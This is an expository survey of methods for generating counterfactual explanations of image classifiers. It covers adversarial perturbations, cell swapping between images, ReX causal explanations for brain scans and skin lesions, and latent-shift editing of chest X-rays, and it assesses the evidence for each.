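Suppose a classifier takes a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in total), with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), multiplies each pixel by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, and adds up the results. Raising each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.001 and lowering each of the others by 0.001 adds 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 per pixel to the score, or about 5 in total. This change moves an image with a score of −4 to about +1, across the decision boundary.

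Nobody could see this change. An ordinary image file has 256 levels of grey, and 0.001 is about a quarter of one level. (Saving the file would round the change away, but a shift of one whole level per pixel is just as hard to see, and would move the score by almost 20.)

The direction of the change matters much more than its size. If the program raised and lowered pixels by 0.001 at random, most of the effects would cancel out and the score would typically move by about 0.02. A classifier can therefore handle camera noise well and still fail when the program uses the gradient to choose the right sign for every pixel's change.

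A visible edit could also raise the score by 5, such as changing each pixel in a 20 by 20 patch by 0.125 in the direction that raises the score. But L2 favours the invisible change, which measures 0.22 against 2.5 for the patch, just as it favoured the haze over the stroke earlier. The two changes are about equal in L1. If the weights differed in size, L1 would favour changing the pixels with the largest weights, but these need not form anything a person would recognise. Goldwasser and Hooker add that a penalty on the number of changed pixels would also rule out legitimate changes to the whole image, such as different lighting.

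For a linear score and the squared L2 distance, the solution has an exact form, which follows from a derivation by Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + m · w / (‖w‖² + 1/λ)

Here w is the list of weights, ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares, and m is the amount by which the score has to rise. The counterfactual is the original image plus a small multiple of the classifier's weights. In the example ‖w‖² is about 502, so with m = 5 and a large λ each pixel changes by 0.001, as before. In a deep network the gradient replaces w, and the program has to recompute it as the image changes.

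Researchers disagree about why deep networks are so vulnerable to adversarial examples. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, reviews the main accounts. One is that adversarial examples lie in regions so improbable that neither the training data nor the test data cover them. Another is that many networks behave almost linearly, as in the arithmetic above, though later work found linearity neither necessary nor sufficient. A third, from Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, is that the training data contain patterns that do predict the class, but that people don't use and small changes can disrupt. If this is right, an invisible change may correctly show what the classifier relies on, but it fails as an explanation because people can't interpret it.

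### Is an adversarial example a kind of counterfactual?

Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name". They thought work on adversarial examples differed in using unsuitable distance measures, which spread small changes over many variables, and in producing images that did not come from a "possible world".

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that neither distance nor possibility separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Both procedures look for the closest input that the classifier puts in another class. Attacks that change a single pixel are as sparse as a change can be, yet they explain nothing. Adversarial images can also exist in the real world, since people have printed them, photographed them with poor cameras and fooled classifiers with the photographs. Browne and Swift conclude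 that the difference is in what the inputs mean. "Your income was too low" is an explanation because the applicant shares the concept of income, while the redness of one pixel is not a reason for anything. On their view, explaining an image classifier requires finding human concepts inside the network. An explanation could then say that a unit responding to hubcaps would have had to be more active for the classifier to choose the label "car". They admit that such units are hard to find, and one that researchers examined responded to cats, foxes and cars.

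Freiesleben replies with a thought experiment about a classifier that is right about every image that has a right answer. Given a picture of a 3, one can still look for the nearest image that the classifier calls a 9, and that image will be a picture of a 9. The classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, because nobody can fool it, so the two can't be the same thing. Freiesleben's definition therefore requires an adversarial example to be misclassified, but allows a counterfactual to be classified rightly or wrongly. A lesser difference is that a counterfactual has to be as close as possible to the original, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough. If counterfactuals didn't have to be as close as possible, a loan applicant might receive one in which both income and gender differ, and wrongly conclude that gender had mattered.

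As for meaning, Freiesleben points out that attackers also target loan data, where every feature is meaningful. Freiesleben adds that some researchers make sensible image counterfactuals without first finding concepts in the network, for example by copying regions from other images.

The thought experiment shows that the two concepts differ, but misclassification is a poor guide to which images are useful. In the brain scan described at the start, the classifier missed the patient's tumour. If an edit leaves the tumour in place and changes the output to "tumour", the edited image is correctly classified, so by Freiesleben's definition it can't be adversarial, even if the edit is invisible noise. In the chest X-ray with the erased drain, the lung is still collapsed but the classifier no longer detects the collapse. That image is misclassified and may count as adversarial, even though it is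 the one an auditor most wants to see. Browne and Swift's criterion handles both cases better, because a viewer can name the drain but not the noise.

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared the methods instead of the concepts. They proved that for locally linear scores, there is an upper limit on the distance between the output of Wachter's method and that of two well-known attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. DeepFool's step is the formula above without the 1/λ and with the decision boundary as the target. They also showed that a counterfactual method and an attack that both search a generator's latent space have the same objective if they use the same generator and hold no feature fixed. On data about criminal defendants, with a neural network classifier, the rank correlation between the changes made by Wachter's method and by DeepFool was 0.97, and for the two generator-based methods it was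 1.00.

These experiments used only tables of named features, so they don't show how the methods compare on images. They do suggest that adding a generator is not enough to turn an attack into an explanation, and that the set of edits the search may make has to change.

### Deleting a region and filling it in

One restriction is to let the program choose where to change the image but not what to put there. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) look for either the smallest region whose replacement lowers the current class's score or the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is replaced. Each pixel starts with a 50% probability of replacement. The program draws random masks from these probabilities, fills in the masked pixels, classifies the results and adjusts the probabilities. This takes about a minute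 per image. The final probabilities form a map of the pixels that matter to the score.

The search can still sometimes succeed without finding the pixels that matter. Chang and colleagues found more stray marks in the maps when they looked for a region to delete than when they looked for one to keep. They suspect the cause is the same freedom that adversarial examples exploit. With 1,000 classes, a deletion succeeds if it raises the probability of any of the other 999. Keeping the score of one particular class high is harder to do by accident, so they looked for regions to keep in the rest of their experiments.

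The choice of filling also affects the explanation. Average colour, blur and random noise are easy to produce, but they look unnatural, and the classifier may react to the odd texture or the edge of the patch instead of the missing object. Chang and colleagues measured how much of each map fell outside a box around the object in 1,971 photographs. A GAN trained to complete pictures kept the most of each map inside the box, but using one means relying on a generator again, though only to draw the background. Filling with the average of the surrounding pixels, which needs no trained model, also gave more focused maps than average colour, blur or noise. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) likewise improved three existing attribution methods by replacing blur and grey patches with a generator's fill.

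Deletion shows that the classifier needed the duck to answer "duck". It doesn't show what would have made it answer "goose".

### Pertinent negatives

Doctors often justify a diagnosis by the symptoms a patient doesn't have. If a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills, flu is more likely than pneumonia. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, call such an absent sign a pertinent negative and look for the equivalent in images. In their example, a handwritten 3 is a 3 partly because it lacks the short horizontal line at the top that would turn it into a 5.

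To find a pertinent negative, the program looks for an addition δ to the image x that minimises

c · L(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖²

L is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class. It stops falling once the other class leads by a chosen margin, so a larger lead brings no further benefit. The two middle terms keep the addition small and sparse. The last term uses an autoencoder, AE, to reconstruct the altered image, and penalizes the image if the reconstruction is poor. The autoencoder is optional and is used only to evaluate the change, not to generate it.

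The main difference from an attack is that the program may only add to the image. (A companion search for pertinent positives may only delete, and looks for the smallest part of the image that is enough for the original class.) The add-only rule by itself offers little protection against adversarial examples. In the linear example, if half of the weights are positive, brightening just those 25,088 pixels by 0.002 raises the score by 5 again. Most of the protection has to come from the sparsity term and the autoencoder. Dhurandhar and colleagues had too few brain-activity scans to train an autoencoder, so they had to do without one for that data.

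The method also needs a pixel value that means "nothing there". Black is an obvious choice for white digits on a black background, and Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest the most common pixel value for colour pictures. This scheme suits medical images poorly. For example, a collapsed lung makes part of a chest X-ray darker, so a program that can only brighten pixels could never draw one.

### Classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes

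Another approach changes the classifier instead of the search. Adversarial training finds the most damaging change to each training image, up to a small fixed size ε, and trains the classifier to give the correct label anyway. The linear example shows why this helps. A change with an L2 size of ε can move a linear score by at most ε‖w‖, which is 0.224 × 22.4, or about 5, for the invisible change above. Resisting such a change requires smaller weights overall, so the classifier can no longer add up thousands of faint cues. It has to rely on features that differ a lot between the classes, which tend to be visible to people.

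The gradients of a robust classifier show recognisable parts of the class, a finding that *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) credits to Tsipras and colleagues. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used one robust classifier, with no separate generator, to generate pictures, fill in missing parts, sharpen blurred images and turn one kind of object into another. They did this just by following the gradient of a class score, the same procedure that yields invisible noise with a standard classifier. Boreiko and colleagues applied the idea to sparse counterfactuals in 2022.

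The cost is that the counterfactual explains the robust classifier. If a hospital uses a standard one, a robust copy may reach its decisions in another way, and if Ilyas and colleagues are right about fragile but predictive patterns, it will ignore exactly the patterns on which the standard classifier partly relies. The hospital could switch to the robust model, but strong robust training tends to lower accuracy. *MAGIC* (2022) looks for a compromise in a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against only very small changes, which keeps a high accuracy and still has usable gradients. That helps someone who is about to train a classifier, not someone who has to audit an existing one. (With diffusion models, researchers instead leave the classifier as it is and filter its gradients.)

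### Perceptual counterfactual geodesics

Zaher and colleagues keep the standard classifier and use a robust network only to measure distance. They agree with Browne and Swift that an adversarial example can come from a possible world, since generators can produce realistic ones. But they reject the claim that no distance measure can separate adversarial examples from explanations, and attribute earlier failures to the choice of measure.

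Their distance compares the internal activations of a robust network at several depths. Let hₖ(x) be the activations at layer k and Nₖ their number. For a small change v to the image, the squared length is approximately

Σₖ (1/Nₖ) · ‖hₖ(x + v) − hₖ(x)‖²

Dividing by Nₖ stops a large layer from dominating. The robust network is a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs, and it has no effect on the decision being explained.

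A geodesic is the shortest path between two points under a given distance, as a great circle is on a globe. To keep the images realistic, the path runs through the latent space of a StyleGAN, a GAN known for detailed pictures, so this method does need a generator. The program places a series of points z₀, z₁, …, z_T between the original image and a real image of the target class, typically with T = 10. It then minimises the energy, which is the sum of the squared lengths of the steps between the corresponding images. For a given total distance, the energy is lowest when the steps are equal. For example, covering a distance of 1 in two steps of 0.5 gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while steps of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

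In the first phase, which lasts 200 optimisation steps, both ends stay fixed while the points between them settle into a smooth path, for example from a cat to a particular dog. In the second phase, which lasts 300 steps, the dog end can move. The program now minimises the energy plus λ times a penalty for missing the target class, and multiplies λ by five every 50 steps, from 0.0001 to about 0.3. Every 50 steps, it also finds the point on the path closest to the cat that the classifier already classifies as a dog, makes it the new end, and fills in the shortened path with new points. This moves the end towards the original cat as long as the classifier still returns "dog".

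The table shows the distances between originals and counterfactuals for the animal pictures. PCG is the new method. The other four also search the latent space, but they start at the original image and move outwards. REVISE penalises pixel distance, and VSGD has no distance penalty. RSGD and RSGD-C correct each step for how the generator distorts distances, which RSGD measures in pixels and RSGD-C in the classifier's features.

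| Method | Pixel L1 | Pixel L2 | Standard network's features | Robust network's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 1.20 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 2.70 |
| VSGD | 1.31 | 1.49 | 1.60 | 2.90 |
| RSGD | 0.85 | 1.32 | 0.70 | 1.85 |
| RSGD-C | 0.93 | 1.45 | 0.65 | 1.75 |
| PCG | 0.79 | 1.14 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

REVISE is closest by L2, the type of distance it minimises. PCG is closest by the other three measures, and its lead is by far the largest in the last column. Zaher and colleagues made that test fairer by scoring the images with a different robust network from the one used to make them, but it still measures the kind of distance PCG was built to minimise. The pattern was the same for faces and plant leaves. The choice of target image mattered little. Starting from 15 different dogs produced counterfactuals for one cat that differed from one another only about a fifth as much as random dogs do.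 PCG took 3.4 minutes per image on a high-end graphics processor, about twice as long as VSGD.

Using a robust classifier cut VSGD's FID from 25.4 to 13.2, but PCG reached 8.5 with a standard classifier. So at least on these pictures, readable counterfactuals didn't require replacing the classifier. The semantic margin of PCG's animal pictures is less certain. It is 0.74 in the main comparison but 0.42 in a later test with what looks like the same set-up, although even 0.42 is far above the best rival's 0.05.

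It is less clear that the new distance fully explains PCG's success. Zaher and colleagues write that it gives adversarial changes a large length, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. A change that hardly affects the robust network's activations has a small length, and robust training is meant to limit the effect of faint adversarial changes. Freiesleben had raised a similar doubt in 2020. An adversarial image looks almost identical to the original, so any sensible distance between them should be small, and a search for the closest image will still find it. PCG may avoid this largely because it starts from a real image of the target class and works back towards the original. Zaher and colleagues call this starting point critical, but the four methods they compare with PCG all start from the original, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the starting point from that of the distance.

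They have some separate evidence for the distance. When they drew paths between two fixed images without a classifier, a standard network's features gave fading and abrupt changes of class along the way, while the robust network's features gave smooth transitions.

For medical scans, the robust network would be the first obstacle. Zaher and colleagues trust their distance most when that network and the generator were trained on similar images, and they used everyday photographs. They suggest that training a full robust network may be impractical where data are scarce.

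## Building counterfactuals from pieces of real images

A program can also take the new content for a counterfactual from a real photograph of the target class. The classifier's training data already contains such photographs, so this approach needs no generator. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, set out the method that most later work of this kind builds on. In their opening example, a classifier labels a bird "crested auklet", and someone asks why the label was not "red-faced cormorant". The explanation is a pair of photographs, one of each species, with the beak marked in both. The marks mean that the classifier would be more likely to label the auklet a cormorant if it had the cormorant's beak.

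### Swapping cells between two images

The method splits the classifier into two parts. The early layers, f, turn an image into a coarse grid of cells, each holding a list of features. In the bird classifier, the grid is 7 by 7 and each cell holds 512 numbers. The later layers, g, turn the grid into a log-probability for every class. The user picks a target class and a distractor image, a real image that the classifier already assigns to that class. The program then replaces cells in the original image's grid with cells from the distractor's grid until g returns the target class.

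With I for the original image and I′ for the distractor image, the edited grid is

f* = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

Here a is a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each cell to replace. P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the distractor's cells so any of them can go in any position. The sign ∘ multiplies each cell by its entry in the list. Suppose the original has three cells, A, B and C, and the distractor has U, V and W. If P reorders the distractor's cells as V, U, W, and a is (0, 1, 0), the edited grid is A, U, C.

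The minimum-edit problem is to find the a and P that

minimise ‖a‖₁, provided that g(f*) is highest for the target class

where ‖a‖₁ is the number of ones in a. Without the minimisation, the program could replace every cell and simply return the distractor image.

Solving this exactly takes too long, because a 7 by 7 grid allows about 2.8 million ways to make just two swaps. Goyal and colleagues therefore search greedily. For the first edit, the program tries each of the 49 distractor cells in each of the 49 positions, running g on all 2,401 candidate swaps. It keeps the swap that most raises the target class's log-probability, then looks for the next one among the cells it has not yet edited. The search needed 5.3 edits on average for the bird classifier when the target was a similar species and 7.4 when it was a random one. This took more than 10,000 runs of g and between one and two seconds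 per image. The greedy search can miss the smallest solution, because some swaps may work only in combination.

For larger grids they propose a continuous relaxation. The entries of a become proportions that add up to one, as do the entries in each row of P, so a cell can be partly replaced by a blend of several others. The program can then follow the gradient instead of trying every swap, and a penalty pushes the proportions towards zero or one. On the bird images, this method chose the same swap as the exhaustive search in 80% of cases, and the target-class probability it reached was on average 92% of the exhaustive search's.

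The choice of distractor image within a species has a limited effect. The program picked the same cell of the original image 78% of the time when given different distractor images of the same species. Agreement fell to 42% when the target species changed, as it should if the explanation depends on which species the original is being contrasted with.

### Does the edited image exist?

The classifier's answer changes for an edited grid of features, but there may be no picture from which f would produce that grid. Goyal and colleagues make composite pictures by pasting the marked region of one photograph onto the other, but they present these only as visualisations. Some are convincing, such as a handwritten digit that gains a stroke on its left and becomes a readable 4, but in one of the bird composites the distractor's long legs replace the original bird's head. The method itself produces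 a pair of marked regions. It yields a counterfactual image only if someone builds the composite and the classifier assigns it to the target class.

The marked regions are also less precise than they look. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 7 by 7 grid corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but a much wider area can influence it. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) gives the width of that area as 212 pixels for the VGG-16 network and 299 for ResNet-50. A cell marked "beak" can therefore carry information about the rest of the bird and the background. When the researchers took ResNet-50's features from a slightly earlier layer, where a smaller area influences each cell, the average number of edits fell from 8.0 to 3.2.

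Goyal and colleagues call their explanations faithful by design because they come from the classifier itself, not a separately trained model. g does return the target class for the edited grid, but this doesn't establish how the classifier would respond to a bird with a different beak. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) adds that swapping features between two unrelated real images can create more artefacts than swapping them between an image and its generated counterpart.

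### Matching parts and using several distractors

The greedy search accepts any swap that raises the target score, even if it puts a head in place of a wing. In Goyal and colleagues' tests, only 20% of the swaps replaced a body part with the same part from the other bird. Vandenhende and colleagues, who picked distractor images at random, measured this share at 8.3% for the same method.

To fix this, they bring in an auxiliary network that describes what each cell shows. Let uᵢ be its description of cell i in the original image and u′ⱼ its description of cell j in the distractor. The score for a match between the two is

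S(i, j) = exp(uᵢ · u′ⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ · u′ₖ / τ)

where the sum runs over all the distractor's cells. The score is close to 1 if cell j resembles cell i much more than the other cells do, and a small τ (here 0.1) sharpens the contrast. The program now picks the swap with the highest value of log-probability plus 0.4 · log S.

The classifier's own features are a poor basis for this matching. The classifier has learned to distinguish kinds of beak in order to tell species apart, so its features for two beaks may be very different. With these features, 10.1% of swaps were between the same parts. The share was 22.0% with an auxiliary network trained on unlabelled everyday photographs, almost the same as with a detector trained on labelled bird parts (22.2%).

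Vandenhende and colleagues also let the program choose cells from several distractor images, since a single bird may be facing the wrong way or have its head hidden. This multiplies the number of candidate swaps. To save time, the program calculates S for all of them, which is cheap, and runs g only on the best-matching 10%. They tested each ingredient on the bird photographs:

| Version | Swaps on labelled parts | Swaps between the same part | Edits needed | Seconds per image |
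|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues' method | 54.6% | 8.3% | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| With part matching | 52.1% | 22.0% | 6.8 | 1.02 |
| With several distractors | 65.6% | 13.8% | 3.5 | 9.98 |
| With both | 69.2% | 36.0% | 3.8 | 10.82 |
| With both, best 10% only | 68.5% | 35.3% | 3.9 | 1.15 |

Part matching alone makes the explanation longer, because the program has to pass over swaps that would have moved the score further, but the extra distractor images more than offset this. Vandenhende and colleagues describe their method as an order of magnitude faster than its rival. It is that much faster than the version with several distractors and no filter, but the original method is still the fastest in the table. On dog photographs, the share of same-part swaps rose from 3.7% to 16.4%, but the number of edits also rose slightly, from 6.3 to 6.6. The researchers think the shares look low partly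 because each part has only one labelled point, even though a part such as a wing may cover two cells.

Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, narrow the choice of cells further. They use a segmentation model to restrict swaps to the animal, and they try the cells that matter most to the current class first. With a ResNet-50 bird classifier, this reduced the number of edits from 3.2 to 3.0, but the share of same-part swaps also fell, from 30.2% to 29.1%. In *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025), the same researchers apply cell swapping to misclassified images. They replace an image's most influential cells with similar cells from correctly classified images until the classifier gets it right, then map the regions that had supported the wrong answer.

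The auxiliary network influences which swaps the user sees, although Vandenhende and colleagues maintain that the explanations remain faithful because the classifier alone decides whether a swap changes the class. Part matching tends to hide faults such as a classifier treating a head in the middle of a wing as strong evidence for a species. Banning swaps outside the animal has the same drawback, because the explanations then can't show that a classifier recognises seabirds by the water around them. These restrictions make more sense when the aim is to teach people about birds.

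### Teaching people to tell birds apart

Goyal and colleagues tested that use with 26 graduate students in machine learning. In each session, a student used nine training photographs to learn to tell two species apart, then classified five new photographs from memory. After a wrong answer in training, the student saw either the regions picked by the counterfactual method, a Grad-CAM heat map, or only a notice that the answer was wrong, depending on the version of the lesson. Average test accuracy was 78.8% with counterfactuals, 74.3% with heat maps and 71.1% with no explanation.

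The order is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weak. Goyal and colleagues report that the advantage over no explanation is significant at a confidence level of 87%, below the customary 95%. The level is 51% for the advantage over heat maps, so chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time. They say the comparison with heat maps needs further study. In a smaller test, nine people without a background in machine learning scored 72.4% with counterfactuals and 61.7% without.

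Vandenhende and colleagues ran a larger study, with 25 paid online workers and 155 pairs of species. The workers saw ten pairs of training photographs, with everything blurred except the region the method chose, and then classified ten test images. With randomly chosen photographs, accuracy was 80.5% for the part-matching method and 76.7% for Goyal and colleagues' method. The researchers then chose photographs on which their own method matched parts better than its rivals. With these, accuracy was 82.1% and 64.3%, respectively.

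The second comparison supports the narrow claim that mismatched parts teach poorly, as expected if a learner sees only a wing next to a head. The random photographs give a fairer comparison of the methods, and there the gap is under four percentage points. No group learned from ordinary, unblurred photographs, so the study can't show whether any of these explanations helped more than ordinary photographs would have.

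### Sufficient and complete explanations

Kelly and colleagues raise a different objection to Goyal and colleagues' method, which is that it leaves unclear why a swap succeeds. The search copies a region because doing so raises the target score, without connecting that region to what the classifier relies on to recognise the target class. Kelly and colleagues' method first identifies the pixels that led the classifier to label other brain scans "tumour", then uses the values of those pixels in the counterfactual. It has no generator, so it avoids explaining one black box with another.

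The method uses definitions from *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025). These definitions rely on masking, which means replacing pixels with a fixed value, usually black. A sufficient explanation is a set of pixels that still gets the original class when everything else is masked, and no pixels can be removed from the set without losing this property. A necessary explanation is a set of pixels that changes the class when masked, with the rest of the image left alone. A complete explanation is both sufficient and necessary, and no smaller part of it is both.

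In one example, a classifier labels a photograph "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46. It gives the same label to a small patch of the photograph on a black background. Adding a few more pixels from the photograph changes the label to "eft", a young newt, and adding the rest changes it back. So a patch that is sufficient on black may not be sufficient in other surroundings. Masking the complete explanation instead changes the label to "leaf beetle".

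In this basic form, a sufficient explanation also doesn't have to preserve the classifier's confidence. In another example, the classifier is 60% confident that a photograph shows a washbasin. The sufficient explanation gets the same answer with only 4% confidence, which is enough because every other class scores lower. The complete explanation is larger and reaches 76%.

### How ReX finds the pixels

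Finding the exact smallest set would mean checking too many subsets to be practical, so Kelly and colleagues approximate it with ReX, a program that needs only the classifier's outputs. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes ReX.

ReX first cuts the image into four rectangles at random. It masks every combination of them and records which of the masked images keep the original class. Each rectangle then gets a responsibility score, equal to one divided by the number of rectangles in the smallest combination that contains it and is sufficient to keep the class. A rectangle that is sufficient by itself scores 1. If two are needed together, each scores 0.5, and a rectangle that belongs to no such combination scores 0.

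ReX then cuts each responsible rectangle into four and repeats the test. If two rectangles were needed together, it leaves one intact while it divides the other. It stops when the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels or all have the same score. Because an unlucky first cut can distort the result, ReX repeats the procedure from many random cuts, 20 by default, and averages the scores. Finally, it starts with a fully masked image and restores pixels in order of responsibility until the classifier predicts the original class again, and it uses the restored pixels as the explanation.

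In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, the averaged scores were concentrated around the rear tyre. In Chockler and colleagues' tests, the explanations covered 3% to 5% of the image on average.

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) acknowledges that almost every masked image ReX creates, such as a small patch on black, is unlike the images the classifier was trained on. The pixels ReX selects therefore partly reflect how the classifier handles mostly black pictures. Chang and colleagues faced the same problem when choosing what to put in deleted regions.

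### From explanations to counterfactuals

Kelly and colleagues run ReX in advance on all the images in a reference set that the classifier labels positive, meaning "tumour" for brain scans or "malignant" for skin lesions. Given a new image that the classifier labels negative, the algorithm then works as follows:

1. It finds the positive image closest to the new one by L2 distance and looks up its explanation.
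2. It collects the values of the pixels in that explanation, removes duplicates and sorts the rest by size.
3. It places a small rectangle on the new image at the position where the explanation was centred in the positive image. A clinician could choose another position.
4. It moves every pixel in the rectangle one step towards the nearest value in the list and classifies the result. If the class has not changed, it takes larger steps, up to a limit on the distance from the original.
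5. If the limit is reached without success, it starts again with a larger rectangle.
6. Once the class changes, it optionally smooths the outline of the edit and returns the image. If no rectangle works, it returns nothing.

Suppose the list contains the brightness values 180, 200 and 220, and three neighbouring pixels in the new scan have the values 90, 120 and 150. All three are closest to 180, so they all become brighter. The search stops as soon as the predicted class changes, which keeps the edit small.

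The researchers tested the method on two existing classifiers. One labels slices of brain scans from patients with low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour. The other labels photographs of skin lesions. They used every test image the classifiers labelled negative, rightly or wrongly, which gave 560 brain slices and 277 skin images. The brain data come from 110 patients, 20% of whom were set aside for testing, so the 560 slices probably come from only about 22 people.

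A counterfactual counted as a success if it changed the class and stayed within a given LPIPS distance of the original image. With complete explanations, the success rate was 85% for brain scans at a distance of up to 0.25, and 67% for skin images at up to 0.48. The limit for skin images is almost twice as loose, so the gap between the two datasets would be wider if both had the same limit.

The main methods used for comparison were GANterfactual, which uses a GAN, and MoPaDi, which uses a diffusion model. Both changed the class of many images but produced images much further from the originals. On skin images, both had higher success rates than the new method once the limit was loose enough, as did a simple alternative that pastes the complete explanation from the positive image onto the new one, often covering the entire lesion.

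### How far the evidence goes

Kelly and colleagues write that every change in their images can be traced to a causal explanation. But the algorithm transfers a sorted list of brightness values. Sorting discards their positions, so a ring, a solid blob and a scatter of dots could all produce the same list. ReX had shown that certain pixels were sufficient in their original arrangement on a black background. That doesn't mean the same brightness values matter in a rectangle on another patient's scan, and the ladybug example shows that a small change can upset such a result.

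The class change is real, because the algorithm checks it directly. But the comparison includes no control to test whether the explanations contribute anything to that change. A simple control would shift the same rectangle by the same amount towards values from a healthy scan, or towards random values. If the class changed just as often, the classifier would be reacting to any disturbance of that size.

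The printed algorithm also has a gap, because it checks the class before smoothing the image but not afterward. Since the search stops as soon as the image crosses the decision boundary, even slight smoothing could move it back. If the researchers calculated their success rates on the smoothed images, those rates already account for such failures, but anyone who follows the algorithm as printed should check the class again after smoothing.

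The success measure favours the new method, which looks for the smallest edit that works, over generators trained to produce convincing images of the target class. Faint changes spread over a whole image also get good distance scores, which is why Bender and colleagues left those scores out in 2026. By Kelly and colleagues' measure, the invisible adversarial changes described earlier would score better than every method in the comparison. This objection applies less to Kelly and colleagues' own edits, because they stay inside one rectangle and the search can't choose a separate direction for each pixel. But the team did not test the edits on a second classifier, which would help to show whether they are adversarial.

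The comparison with generators is even weaker, because both generators ran on their default settings. The GAN's brain images were so similar to one another that Kelly and colleagues conclude it had learned to turn every scan into much the same picture. Measured by L1 and L2, every image was further from its original than 99% of pairs of different scans are from each other. The GAN seems to have failed to train properly on these data, so its results are weak evidence of what a well-tuned GAN could do. They do support the researchers' practical point that generators need a lot of data and careful training, which a hospital may not be able to provide.

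The paper responds to the complaint that a brightened rectangle looks nothing like a tumour by arguing that clinical plausibility "is not a prerequisite for model auditing". That is a sound argument for auditing, but the paper also offers the images to clinicians who want to understand a classifier's failures, and no clinician took part in the study. A clinician would still have to work out what the edit means. Choosing the region to edit may help more with this than searching for the smallest edit. A radiologist could brighten a tumour that the classifier had missed, then brighten an equally large patch of healthy tissue by the same amount. If the classifier answered "tumour" both times, it would probably be responding to brightness alone.

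## Generating counterfactuals with autoencoders and GANs

Most methods for making counterfactual images use a generator, despite the data and training it needs. They change the latent code, the short list of numbers from which the generator produces the image, instead of editing the pixels directly. Because the generator has learned from real images, changing the code tends to produce a difference that a person can recognise, such as a wider heart or a more open mouth.

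The earlier classifier with 50,176 weights of 0.1 or −0.1 shows why this helps. Raising its score by 5 took a change of only 0.001 per pixel, because the program could choose the right sign for every pixel. Suppose a generator can only brighten a patch of 100 by 100 pixels evenly. If the signs of the weights in the patch are random, they mostly cancel, and the weights typically add up to about 10 or −10, compared with 1,000 if they were all positive. To move the score by 5, the whole patch then has to change by about 0.5, half the range from black to white, which anyone would notice.

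### Latent shift

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, describe the simplest method of this kind, which they developed for chest X-rays. It needs a classifier f and an autoencoder with an encoder E and a decoder D. The two can be trained separately, so the method works with an existing classifier. For an image x, the program computes

z = E(x)

z_λ = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z

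x′_λ = D(z_λ)

The gradient in the second line is the direction in which the classifier's output rises fastest as the code changes. The program calculates it once and moves the code along it in a straight line. A positive λ strengthens the image features that raise the output, and a negative λ weakens them. Decoding the codes for a range of λ gives a series of images, which Cohen and colleagues play as a short animation.

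Suppose an image has four pixels and its code has two numbers. The first number sets the brightness of the two left pixels and the second sets the brightness of the two right pixels, so D(z) = (z₁, z₁, z₂, z₂). The classifier's score is 3x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 2x₄ − 0.6, and a positive score means "disease". A search through the pixels would follow the gradient (3, −1, 2, −2), brightening one pixel in each half and darkening the other. The gradient for the code is (3 − 1, 2 − 2) = (2, 0), so latent shift changes the left half evenly and leaves the right half alone. If the code is (0.2, 0.5), the decoded image scores −0.2. With λ = 0.1, the code becomes (0.4, 0.5), which brightens the left half from 0.2 to 0.4 and raises the score to 0.2, changing the classification to "disease".

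Cohen and colleagues choose the range of λ separately for each image, so that the classifier's prediction falls by 30% at one end and rises by 5% at the other. They found that diseases were clearest when the series of images removed them. The series may not contain a counterfactual in the strict sense, which requires the predicted class to change, because a prediction that starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% is still above 0.5. Anyone who needs a change of class has to keep adjusting λ until it happens.

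### How much the code can hold

The quality of the edits depends heavily on the length of the code. Cohen and colleagues used 4,608 numbers for images of 224 by 224 pixels, after trying other lengths on X-rays of enlarged hearts. With a much longer code, the edits were spotty and didn't clearly change the size of the heart. This fits the arithmetic above, since a decoder that can draw finer patterns gives the search more ways to change the score without making a coherent change to the image. With too short a code, small structures such as the ribs disappeared.

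Even at the chosen length, the autoencoder loses information that the classifier uses. In the four-pixel example, suppose the original image was (0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4) and the encoder averaged each half. The original scores 0.2 ("disease"), but its reconstruction, (0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5), scores −0.2, so the class changes before the program has shifted anything.

Cohen and colleagues measured this effect on real X-rays. Encoding and decoding alone lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.12 for images with the disease and 0.04 for images without it. In the worst case, one classifier's average prediction for fluid around the lungs fell from 0.54 to 0.32. A fair comparison is therefore between the edited image and the unedited reconstruction, as in latent shift, but this explains the classifier's response to the reconstruction rather than to the original X-ray. If the autoencoder erased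 a faint sign that led to the diagnosis, no value of λ will restore it.

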